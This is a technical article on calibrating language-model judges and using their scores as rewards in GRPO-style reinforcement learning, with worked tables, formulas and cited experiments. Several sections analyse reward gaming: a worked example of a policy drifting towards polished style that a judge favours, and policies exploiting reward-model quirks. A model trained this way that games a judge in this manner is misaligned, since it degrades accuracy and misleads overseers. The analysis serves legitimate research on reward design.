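Results vary as much when a model checks its own work. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, models answered school science questions and then judged whether their answers were true. The probability they gave to "True" had an ECE of 0.32 to 0.34 for a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled to 8 billion parameters, but 0.06 to 0.08 for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft.

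### Scoring one answer without a reference

Before using any judge in training, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one built by their employer, FuturixAI, on 1,024 answers from each of the five benchmarks described above. They measured the probability it gave that a single answer was right, which is what a reward requires. The judge is built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a trained output layer that assigns a probability to each option in a question without writing any text. For comparison, they gave the original Qwen model the same prompt and used the probabilities it assigned to the verdict words.

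| Benchmark | Answers right | Raw ECE, their judge | Raw ECE, verdict word | Right when their judge gave over 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 0.084 | 0.133 | 87% of 128 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 0.096 | 0.094 | 94% of 224 |
| IFEval | 50% | 0.086 | 0.199 | 91% of 197 |
| GPQA | 39% | 0.118 | 0.100 | 76% of 49 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.211 | 74% of 487 |

The new output layer clearly improved calibration on MATH, code and IFEval, but not on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. High scores from the new judge were fairly trustworthy on MATH. The 87% figure is based on 128 answers, so its margin of error is about six points and the true figure could be above 90%. On code, the judge scored nearly half of the answers above 0.9, and a quarter of those were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that only reads a program, without running it, cannot detect the unusual input that makes the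 program fail a hidden test. If so, recalibration could lower the judge's scores but could not help it identify which programs fail.

They recalibrated both judges with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled answers:

> new score = σ(a · logit(s) + b), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

The values of a and b fitted on MATH show that both judges' raw scores were too high. For their judge, a was 1.036 and b was −0.556, which lowered a raw 0.9 to 0.85 and a raw 0.5 to 0.36. For the verdict word, a was 0.718 and b was −0.799, which lowered a raw 0.9 to 0.69, a larger correction at the top of the scale.

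On all four other benchmarks, the MATH values lowered the new judge's ECE but raised the verdict word's ECE. On IFEval, the verdict word's ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.300. The MATH values lower nearly every score, so many of the verdict word's scores on IFEval must already have been too low. On code, the new judge's ECE was 0.142 with the MATH values and fell to 0.090 with 100 labelled answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how calibration corrections transfer between eight kinds of task, using 13 judges that each state a probability. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, did harm in only 9% when they fitted it on 16 labelled answers from the new task.

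The scalar reward model in Agnihotri and Kapoor was Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its sigmoid scores averaged 0.90, but 47% of the answers were right. Platt scaling with 100 labels reduced its ECE from 0.455 to 0.073. Its Brier score was then 0.217, about the same as the verdict word's 0.222, while the new judge scored 0.184. A constant guess of 0.47 would have scored about 0.25, so even after correction the reward model and the verdict word were only a little better than guessing the overall share of right answers every time.

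The new judge also had the best AUROC, 0.81 against 0.71 for each of the other two. But AUROC here was pooled over many questions with one answer each, so it doesn't measure how well any of the three would rank several answers to the same problem.

Some of the information in a judge's activations is not reflected in its verdict word. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,600 labels to fit a new output layer to the original Qwen model's activations, its Brier score improved from 0.217 to 0.198. Fitting a layer in the same way to the new judge's activations gave 0.177, so the new judge's earlier training had also helped.

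Developers can also train a judge to report sensible confidence. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, started with Qwen3-8B, which gave high ratings to almost everything when asked to rate pairs of solutions from 0 to 10. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward based on log loss. To avoid infinite penalties, they converted each rating v into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9:

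> p = 0.1 + 0.08 · v

The best rating for a solution with a 70% chance of being right is 7.5, and a rating of 10 means the chance is 90% or more. Training widened the gap between the ratings of right and wrong solutions to competition problems. When the researchers added harder coding problems, the ratings bunched around 5, the natural choice for a judge that cannot tell which solutions are right. They responded by allowing longer reasoning and removing the hardest problems.

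### Judges that receive the reference answer

All the measurements so far, except Afrin and Shihab's, come from judges without a reference answer. Su and colleagues gave their judges one but did not report the probabilities behind their guess. Nobody else appears to have published the distribution of verdict-word probabilities for a judge given a reference answer on mathematics.

They did measure agreement. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o graded the same responses, and Cohen's kappa between their verdicts was above 0.86 on mathematics and above 0.88 on college exam questions. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

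> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both judges accept 60% of answers, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.6² + 0.4²), so a kappa of 0.86 corresponds to agreement on about 93%. The judges can agree and both be wrong, since two models can misread the same notation in the same way. Kappa also doesn't measure calibration, because it uses only the verdicts. A verdict that Qwen gave with a probability of 0.6 counts as much as one it gave with 0.99.

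Su and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts that Qwen had sampled for each answer, and found that the number of samples made little difference to kappa. This suggests that Qwen nearly always gave the same verdict on the same answer, which fits near-certain probabilities. If it had given its preferred verdict a probability of 0.9 every time, one sample in ten would have contradicted the majority. With the acceptance rates above, a kappa of 0.86 for the majority would then have dropped to about 0.68 for single verdicts. However, sampling at a low temperature, which favours the likelier word even more, would also produce stable verdicts from less certain probabilities. An overall kappa can also hide a minority of answers on which Qwen was unsure.

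Results from pairwise comparisons suggest the same. GPT-4.1 gave its verdicts a probability of about 0.98 on hard comparisons without a reference, so a similar model might well be at least as certain when it only had to match "3 hours" with "3 hours". But GPT-4.1 was wrong in more than a third of those comparisons, so Su and colleagues' guess could be correct even if their judges' certainty was unjustified.

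Su and colleagues also suggest that matching is more ambiguous on exam questions in other subjects, which would make the judge's probabilities more cautious there. The kappa values don't show this, since agreement was at least as high on those questions as on mathematics. But two judges could hesitate over the same answers and still reach the same verdicts, and only the probabilities could show that hesitation.

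Benchmarks for reference-based judges could have measured calibration. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges on about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics and the sciences. Their benchmark is called *VerifyBench*, the same name as the one by Yan and colleagues. In one setting, the judge received only the final answer and the reference, and could write at most eight tokens. The best judge was right 89% of the time. The probability of each verdict could have been recorded, but the reported scores are accuracy and recall, which are calculated from the verdicts alone.

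Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built another benchmark from more than 1.3 million model responses. They first had three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, check each response against the reference answer, and discarded as trivial every case on which all three agreed. The remaining cases make a demanding test, but judges are probably least confident about them, so probabilities measured on such a benchmark would understate a judge's confidence on the ordinary answers in a training run.

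The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Afrin and Shihab, who define the judge's input as the prompt, the candidate answer and the reference, and ask for a probability between 0 and 1. Eight judges with between 1 and 7 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.414 before any correction, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. The scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 on test sets of 24 answers. A judge that gave only probabilities of 0 or 1 and was wrong on 21 of the 24 answers would score exactly 0.875.

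These were small models that stated a number without reasoning first, and the average covers summaries and trivia as well as school mathematics and code. It is therefore little evidence about the verdict-word probabilities of a 72-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Su and colleagues released the 7-billion-parameter judge they trained on the larger model's verdicts, so anyone with a set of labelled answers could measure how certain it is and how often it is right when it is certain.

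## How a judge's score becomes a training signal

An error in a judge's score harms training only if it changes the policy update, and many errors do not. Even a badly miscalibrated judge can move the policy in exactly the right direction, and perfect calibration does not rule out updates in the wrong direction.

### Which errors reach the update

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it raises the average reward by following its slope. Take a single problem, and let π(a) be the probability that the policy writes answer a. The true reward r(a) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average reward E[r(a)] is the policy's accuracy on that problem. The slope of this accuracy with respect to the policy's weights is

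> true gradient = E[r(a) · ∇log π(a)]

Here ∇log π(a) is the direction in which a change of the weights raises the log-probability of answer a fastest. A judge supplies a score s(a) in place of r(a), with an error e(a) = s(a) − r(a). Substituting the score gives

> judge's gradient = true gradient + E[e(a) · ∇log π(a)]

The last term, the bias, is zero whenever the error is the same for every answer, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and so ∇log π(a) averages to zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses the same identity to justify subtracting the group mean. A judge that scores every answer to a problem 0.3 too high is miscalibrated, but it trains the policy just as well as a judge without that error.

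Calibration makes a judge's errors average to zero among answers that receive the same score. For the bias in the gradient to be zero, the errors must also be uncorrelated with ∇log π(a), and so with anything about an answer that training can make more or less common. Judge A, which gave 0.4 to every answer when 40% were right, meets the first condition but not the second. Its error is 0.4 − r(a), so the bias is exactly minus the true gradient, which it cancels, and the policy learns nothing.

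A calibrated judge can also do harm. Suppose that half of a policy's 100 answers to a problem are polished, with headings and a confident tone, and half are plain. An imaginary judge gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.4, and favours polish:

| | Polished | Plain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right among answers given 0.6 | 22 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 50 |
| Right among answers given 0.4 | 2 of 10 | 18 of 40 | 20 of 50 |
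| Share right | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Average score | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The last column shows perfect calibration, but the judge scores polished answers 0.12 higher on average, even though plain answers are right slightly more often. If training can change only how often the policy writes in a polished style, the policy drifts towards polish and its accuracy falls from 50% to 48%. Once all answers are polished, the judge is no longer calibrated, because only 55% of the answers it scores 0.6 are right, and only 20% of those it scores 0.4.

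Multicalibration requires scores to match accuracy within many groups, so it would prevent this if polished answers were one of the groups. But Detommaso and colleagues formed their groups from features of the prompt. Protecting a training run would require groups based on features of the answers, including features that the policy has not yet learned to produce.

### The margin

The bias takes a simple form if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Let m₁ be the judge's average score on right answers and m₀ its average score on wrong ones. The expected score of any answer is then

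> E[s(a)] = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) · r(a)

The constant m₀ drops out of the gradient, as any constant does, which leaves

> judge's gradient = (m₁ − m₀) · true gradient

The factor m₁ − m₀ is the margin. If it is positive, the update points in the right direction, however wrong the scores are as probabilities. For yes-or-no verdicts, m₁ is the true-positive rate (the share of right answers accepted) and m₀ is the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted). Their difference is Youden's index, J, introduced in 1950 to evaluate diagnostic tests. Gupta and Joshi use it to describe how random grader errors scale the training signal. In one study in their survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500, a test set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language-model judge in the same study rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted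 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

The margin is not a measure of calibration or of ranking ability. If the 100 answers of the earlier example all belonged to one problem, judge B, which gave 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones, would have a margin of only 0.1 despite its perfect ranking. Judge C would have a margin of 0.44. For a calibrated judge, the margin turns out to equal two terms of the Brier decomposition divided by each other:

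> margin = resolution / uncertainty

This follows because the margin is the covariance of s and r divided by the variance of r, and calibration makes that covariance equal to the variance of s, which is the resolution. For judge C, 0.107 / 0.24 gives the same 0.44. A calibrated judge therefore never has a negative margin, but its margin can be zero. These quantities must also be computed within one problem. Judge D, which looked only at the problem, has a margin of 0.375 across all problems but zero within each one.

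A margin that is equally low on every problem does little harm, because a higher learning rate offsets it and Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels it. Variation in the margin between problems changes which problems dominate the update.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does under GRPO, where the standard deviation σ of the verdicts also enters:

> average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ

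In their simplified model of training, wrong answers die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is zero. Their runs on Python code show the same reversal. They conclude that noise affects the rate of learning but not its outcome, and estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5.

That estimate is too simple even within their model, because the errors also change σ. It holds for a problem that the policy solves half the time, where a judge that accepts a quarter of wrong answers and rejects a quarter of right ones halves the learning speed. On a problem solved 10% of the time, the same judge reduces learning to a third of full speed. The kind of error also matters. On that harder problem, learning runs at 30% of full speed if the judge accepts half of all wrong answers, but at 69% if it instead rejects half of all right answers,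 although J is 0.5 in both cases. On a problem solved 90% of the time, the two figures swap. The delay grows late in training. Rad and colleagues' formulas imply that each further tenfold cut in the share of wrong answers then takes about 3.2 times as long as the previous one with a perfect grader, but ten times as long with a grader that rejects some right answers.

Noise that varies independently from answer to answer causes no bias, but it makes single updates less reliable. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's score as the true reward plus such noise and calculates how often an advantage keeps its correct sign. If the noise is as large as the spread of the true rewards, an answer one standard deviation above its group's average gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time in a group of eight. Averaging over more groups reduces this error.

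It doesn't reduce the bias in the example with polished answers. The judge in that example has a small positive margin, 0.04, but the margin formula doesn't apply because the judge's errors depend on style as well as correctness. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic. A policy can learn to trigger them, unlike random errors.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

Adding a constant to every score in a group shifts the mean by the same amount, and multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies the standard deviation too, so neither change affects GRPO's advantages. Here are three graders for a group with one right and three wrong answers:

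| Scores | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (answer key) | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.60, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 |

With the division, the hesitant judge in the last row produces the same update as the answer key. Without it, the hesitant judge's update is a quarter the size of the more confident judge's. Judge B would also produce a full-sized update under GRPO, because it gives one score to every right answer and the other to every wrong answer.

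Most recalibration methods do more than shift and stretch the scores, so the division does not cancel them completely. If a judge gives three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The Platt correction that Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted to their verdict-word judge on MATH changes the scores to about 0.69, 0.31 and 0.09, and the advantages to +1.31, −0.20 and −1.11. The order stays the same, and the largest change is that training now slightly discourages the middle answer. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction for a method that rescales rewards problem by problem. GRPO's division removes the rescaling entirely when rewards are binary, but when they are continuous it alters the effect without generally removing it.

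Division is fairly harmless for binary rewards because their spread cannot be very small. In a group of eight with at least one accepted and one rejected answer, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that the update then equals

> σ · (average of ∇log π over accepted answers − average over rejected answers)

Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. With it, for large groups, GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) rather than the success rate p, which gives more weight to problems where p is near 0 or 1.

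A judge's probabilities have no such lower limit on their spread. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and the judge sensibly gives them 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.007, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The wrong answer scored 0.03 is reinforced almost as strongly as the right answer in the table. With a correct binary reward, all four advantages would be zero. If the judge's scores were centred but not divided by the standard deviation, the largest advantage would be 0.01. The small constant that many programs add to the divisor hardly helps, since a constant of 0.0001 only lowers the largest advantage to 1.39.

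Such groups are common. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability that all G answers in a group are right or all are wrong as

> pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a problem has a 5% success rate, a group of eight answers has a 66% chance of being all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies the same formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates and gets 44% overall. An error-free binary reward gives no update for any of these groups. A probability reward usually gives one, and GRPO scales it to full size by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

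This complicates Su and colleagues' explanation for why probabilities and verdicts trained equally well. Near-certain probabilities behave like verdicts in a group with both right and wrong answers. But in a group of only right answers, one may score 0.998 and another 0.999, and dividing by the group's spread would turn that small difference into a strong preference. Near-certainty makes the two rewards equivalent only if the scores are identical, if they are so close that the small constant in the divisor outweighs their spread, or if training does not divide by each group's spread.

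Researchers in other areas have met the same problem. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls it "illusory advantage". A reward model gave nearly identical scores to the images in a group, and the division magnified the differences until the policy was optimizing for quirks of the reward model. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents earned a small extra reward for predictions at each step. When every attempt in a group had failed, this extra reward could dominate the advantages, which reached sizes of 7 to 9. Training collapsed every time, and changing the weight of the extra reward over a tenfold range made no clear difference because the division cancelled the weight. These runs pooled up to 200 steps in one group, which allows much larger advantages than a group of eight answers does.

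Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a less extreme case in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They trained models to recommend films, books and music, and one of their rewards was the share of people answering a request who had named the recommended title. If 40 people answered, a title that one of them named could get the same advantage as a title that all 40 named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A different model trained stably with a control on output length and did about as well as with a binary reward, so Li and colleagues describe the fortyfold amplification as a worst case. Dividing by the group's spread even improved the results of the smaller model they tested.

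The danger therefore depends on how much of the small spread in scores is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the lower limit on the squared error of GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so cutting their standard deviation to a tenth raises that limit a hundredfold. If a judge's scores of 0.01 and 0.03 reflect a real difference in the chance that the answers are right, the update is too large but points the right way on average. If the scores reflect length or phrasing, the policy learns to change those instead.

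Designers can keep the scale of the scores by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did with Dr. GRPO. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), He and colleagues did the same for rewards that encode a target level of confidence. Li and colleagues also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group whose scores barely differ gets only tiny advantages. In either case, calibration matters again, because the gap between two scores now determines the size of the update.

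### Is a calibrated reward a Bayesian update?

Many training recipes add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. With a judge's score as the reward, the objective becomes

> E[s(a)] − β · KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = E[log(π(a) / π₀(a))]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. With it, the best policy is

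> π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(s(a) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives in a few lines, rewrites the objective as β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*). Only the second part depends on the policy, and it is best when π equals π*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(s/β) as the evidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite that reading when they write that calibration makes the objective "a principled Bayesian update". The natural thing to update on is the fact that the answer is right. Bayes' rule then gives

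> P(a | right) = π₀(a) · P(right | a) / P(right)

A judge's calibrated probability s(a) is an estimate of P(right | a), so the starting policy should be multiplied by s(a), not by exp(s(a)/β). The two agree only if the reward is β·log s(a). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the general point that the reward plays the part of a log likelihood. Using the probability itself as the reward gives different results, as three pairs of answers with equal starting probability show:

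| Judge's probabilities | Ratio under Bayes' rule | Probability as reward, β = 0.577 | Probability as reward, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 2 | 2 | about 10¹⁷⁴ |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 2 | 1.41 | about 10⁸⁷ |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 | 1.02 | about 22,000 |

The middle value of β gives the right result for the first pair, but no value does so for all three. The last column uses the β that Agnihotri and Kapoor chose, at which the best policy would almost never write the second answer of any pair. Their runs lasted 100 steps, so the policy may not have come close to that optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early.

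The claim is therefore wrong as stated, although it nearly holds for a judge that is both certain and correct. With such a judge, Bayes' rule would remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones has nearly the same effect when β is small, because it multiplies the probability of each right answer by exp(1/β) relative to each wrong one.

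GRPO's division moves the result further from Bayes' rule. Mroueh shows that with standardized binary rewards, each round of training favours accepted answers by a factor of

> exp(1 / (β · √(p(1 − p))))

where p is the success rate in the previous round. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often the policy already succeeds, which has no place in Bayes' rule. Even a reward of β·log s(a) would not give the Bayesian result once GRPO had standardized it.

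A designer may not want the Bayesian result. Applying Bayes' rule to judge C's 100 answers would raise the policy's accuracy from 40% to 67%. Using the probability as the reward with a very small β would leave only the answers that judge C gave 0.8, and 80% of those are right. The Bayesian update preserves variety, because it keeps less likely answers in proportion to their chance of being right. But a logarithmic reward is much more sensitive to miscalibration at low probabilities. If a judge gives a right answer 0.0001 when it should give 0.01, the probability reward falls by about 0.01, but the logarithmic reward falls by 4.6.

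If training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that rises with its score and depends on nothing else, a calibrated judge cannot lower the policy's accuracy. Many miscalibrated judges offer the same guarantee, because it requires only that higher-scored answers are right more often. The guarantee doesn't carry over to real policies, because training can't adjust each answer separately. Raising the probability of one polished answer also raises that of others, which is how the judge in the first example did harm.

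### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Without division by the group's spread, a reward can rank every answer correctly and still teach very little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through the reward variance, meaning the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to one prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

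> (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit rises tenfold. The proof works because answers with nearly equal rewards give the policy almost no slope to follow. Razin and colleagues also showed that the higher derivatives shrink along with the slope, which prevents a small initial slope from steepening quickly. In a second theorem, they proved that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a high reward to one good answer and may rank almost all the others wrongly.

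Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to answer chat prompts. A strong reward model stood in for human preferences and defined the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on the strong model's preferences, varying the proportion of answers that came from Pythia itself. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. All rewards were on a common scale.

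| Reward | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's own answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the trained reward models even worked better than the true reward. Across the five trained reward models and the squeezed one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six rewards are a small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to the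 squeezed reward, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The less accurate models also lost their advantage with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell.

A reward model can suit one policy and not another, because the variance of its scores depends on which answers the policy writes. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's own score the most, but the reward model was inaccurate and training with it did not lead to the best answers.

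These experiments used preferences rather than right and wrong answers. They also used the RLOO algorithm, which does not divide by the spread of rewards within each group. GRPO does, so it would cancel out any effect that shrank all the reward differences within a group by the same factor. Razin and colleagues doubt that scaling up the rewards would really solve the problem, because it also amplifies the sampling noise, and in preliminary tests it did not change the pattern.

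For answers that are right or wrong, an answer key has a reward variance of p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on the problem. A judge that is calibrated on that problem has a variance equal to p(1 − p) times its margin, so its variance can't exceed the answer key's. Recalibrating an overconfident judge usually lowers the variance, and it can shrink some score gaps more than others. The Platt correction for Agnihotri and Kapoor's verdict-word judge shrinks the gap between scores of 0.9 and 0.5 from 0.40 to 0.38, and the gap between 0.5 and 0.1 from 0.40 to 0.23. Under Dr. GRPO, that correction would reduce the weight of problems on which the best answer gets only 0.5.

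## Yes-or-no verdicts compared with probabilities as rewards

Few researchers have compared a policy trained on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts with one trained on the same judge's probabilities. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) made twelve such comparisons in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (later retitled *Crossing the Reward Bridge*).

### The experiment

Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without the usual training to follow instructions, and used 30,000 problems from one of two datasets. One contains the school mathematics questions mentioned earlier. The other, ExamQA, contains college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and civil engineering. These were originally multiple-choice, but Su and colleagues removed the wrong options, so the policy had to write the answer itself. They translated both datasets from Chinese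 with GPT-4o-mini.

Each policy learned from one of two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or a 7-billion-parameter model that Su's team had trained on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts. Both judges received the problem, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response. The binary reward was 1 for a verdict of YES and 0 otherwise, and the probability reward was essentially P(YES).

The runs used three training algorithms. REINFORCE, the oldest, weights the update for each answer by its reward. RLOO does the same after subtracting the average reward of the other answers to the same problem, of which there were three here. REINFORCE++, a newer variant of REINFORCE, adds steps to stabilize training. For all three, Su and colleagues first subtracted the batch's mean reward from each reward and divided the result by the batch's standard deviation, whereas GRPO does this separately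 for each problem.

They tested the trained policies on 9,000 mathematics questions and 6,000 exam questions, with these results (percentage of answers graded right):

| Algorithm | Judge | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, probability | Exam questions, binary | Exam questions, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
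| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Before training, the policy scored 43.4% on mathematics and 15.0% on exam questions. On mathematics, the scores from the two rewards differed by at most 0.8 points in all six pairs, and the binary reward was ahead in five. On exam questions, probability rewards scored 3.7 and 3.9 points higher than binary rewards with REINFORCE and 2.2 and 1.9 points higher with RLOO, but 1.5 and 0.1 points lower with REINFORCE++. Su's team cite the scores of 31.2 and 27.3, the widest gap among the twelve pairs, to show that probabilities can help on such questions.

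### The proposed explanation

Su and colleagues suspect that the judge was nearly certain about mathematical answers because it is relatively easy to decide whether such an answer matches the reference. If so, a reward of 0.999 or 0.001 would have practically the same effect as 1 or 0. They expect the judge to be less certain on exam questions, and suggest that the probability reward helps there because it gives ambiguous answers a cautious score.

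The claim that matching is easy is doubtful for this dataset. Even the elementary-school reference answers average 34 words, and some cover several sub-questions. The judge receives only the last line of the response and is prompted to answer NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. It could therefore reject a correct response that answers part (a) on one line and part (b) on the next.

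Su and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on the verdicts of the 72-billion-parameter judge. The policy reached 58.8% on mathematics with the smaller judge and 62.7% with the larger one, which suggests that matching is not easy.

The test scores of other models are even stranger. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 44.2% on the elementary-school questions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, scored 27.6%, well below the untrained 7B policy's 43.1%. A reasoning model of that size is unlikely to fail almost three quarters of elementary-school problems because it cannot solve them. It may have spread its answers over several lines or run out of space, or some translated reference answers may be faulty. If so, part of the policy's gain of nearly 20 points may have come from learning to put a complete answer on the last line, which either reward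 could teach.

Su and colleagues only infer the judge's certainty from the equal results. Near-certainty would produce equal results, but other things could too, so the results do not establish that the judge was nearly certain.

The smaller judge may well have been more certain than the larger one. It was trained only on the larger judge's yes-or-no verdicts, so an answer the larger judge rated 0.55 could be labeled YES. A model trained on such labels learns to estimate how likely the larger judge is to accept an answer, and that probability can be close to 1 even when the larger judge was unsure. It is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right if the larger judge tends to repeat the same mistake.

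Judge probabilities near 0 or 1 give nearly the same rewards as yes-or-no verdicts in these runs, because the runs divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could magnify tiny differences within a group, as described earlier. If the judge accepts about half of the batch, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.5, so a difference of 0.001 becomes only 0.002.

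### Sampled and thresholded verdicts

How much we can learn about the judge's certainty from the equal results depends on how the judge chose its verdicts. Su and colleagues write that the verdict is "sampled" from the judge. If the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.8, sampling from its unmodified probabilities would produce a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average would be 0.8, the same as the probability reward. The two rewards would then differ only in noise, however uncertain the judge was.

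Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, a study of rewards from model-graded checklists, calculate how much noise a single verdict adds. For a verdict that is YES with probability μ, the variance it adds to the update for one answer is

> μ(1 − μ) · ‖∇log π(a)‖²

where the last factor is the squared length of the gradient for that answer. The factor μ(1 − μ) is 0.01 when μ is 0.99, 0.16 when it is 0.8, and at most 0.25. Averaging several independent verdicts on the same answer would divide it by their number. The probability reward is what that average would approach with an unlimited number of verdicts.

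The alternative is to threshold, which means giving a reward of 1 whenever YES is more likely than NO. A setting called the temperature, T, connects the two methods. If the judge's original probability of YES is p and it chooses only between YES and NO, it picks YES with probability

> p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 1, this equals p. At T = 0.5, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.16. As T approaches 0, these approach 1 and 0, so sampling a verdict becomes equivalent to thresholding p at 0.5.

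Consider a confident judge that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.01, and a hesitant judge that gives them 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose that half of the answers in a large batch are right. The last column shows the average gap between right and wrong answers after dividing by the batch's standard deviation:

| Judge | Reward | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
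| Confident | Sampled verdict | 1 in 99% of cases | 1 in 1% of cases | 1.96 |
| Confident | Thresholded verdict | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Confident | Probability | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Hesitant | Sampled verdict | 1 in 80% of cases | 1 in 30% of cases | 1.01 |
| Hesitant | Thresholded verdict | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Hesitant | Probability | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.00 |

All three rewards are nearly equivalent for the confident judge. For the hesitant judge, thresholded verdicts and probabilities still produce identical updates, because the division removes the difference in scale. Thresholded verdicts and probabilities should therefore give equal results on mathematics even when the judge is far from certain, as long as it hesitates by the same amount on every problem.

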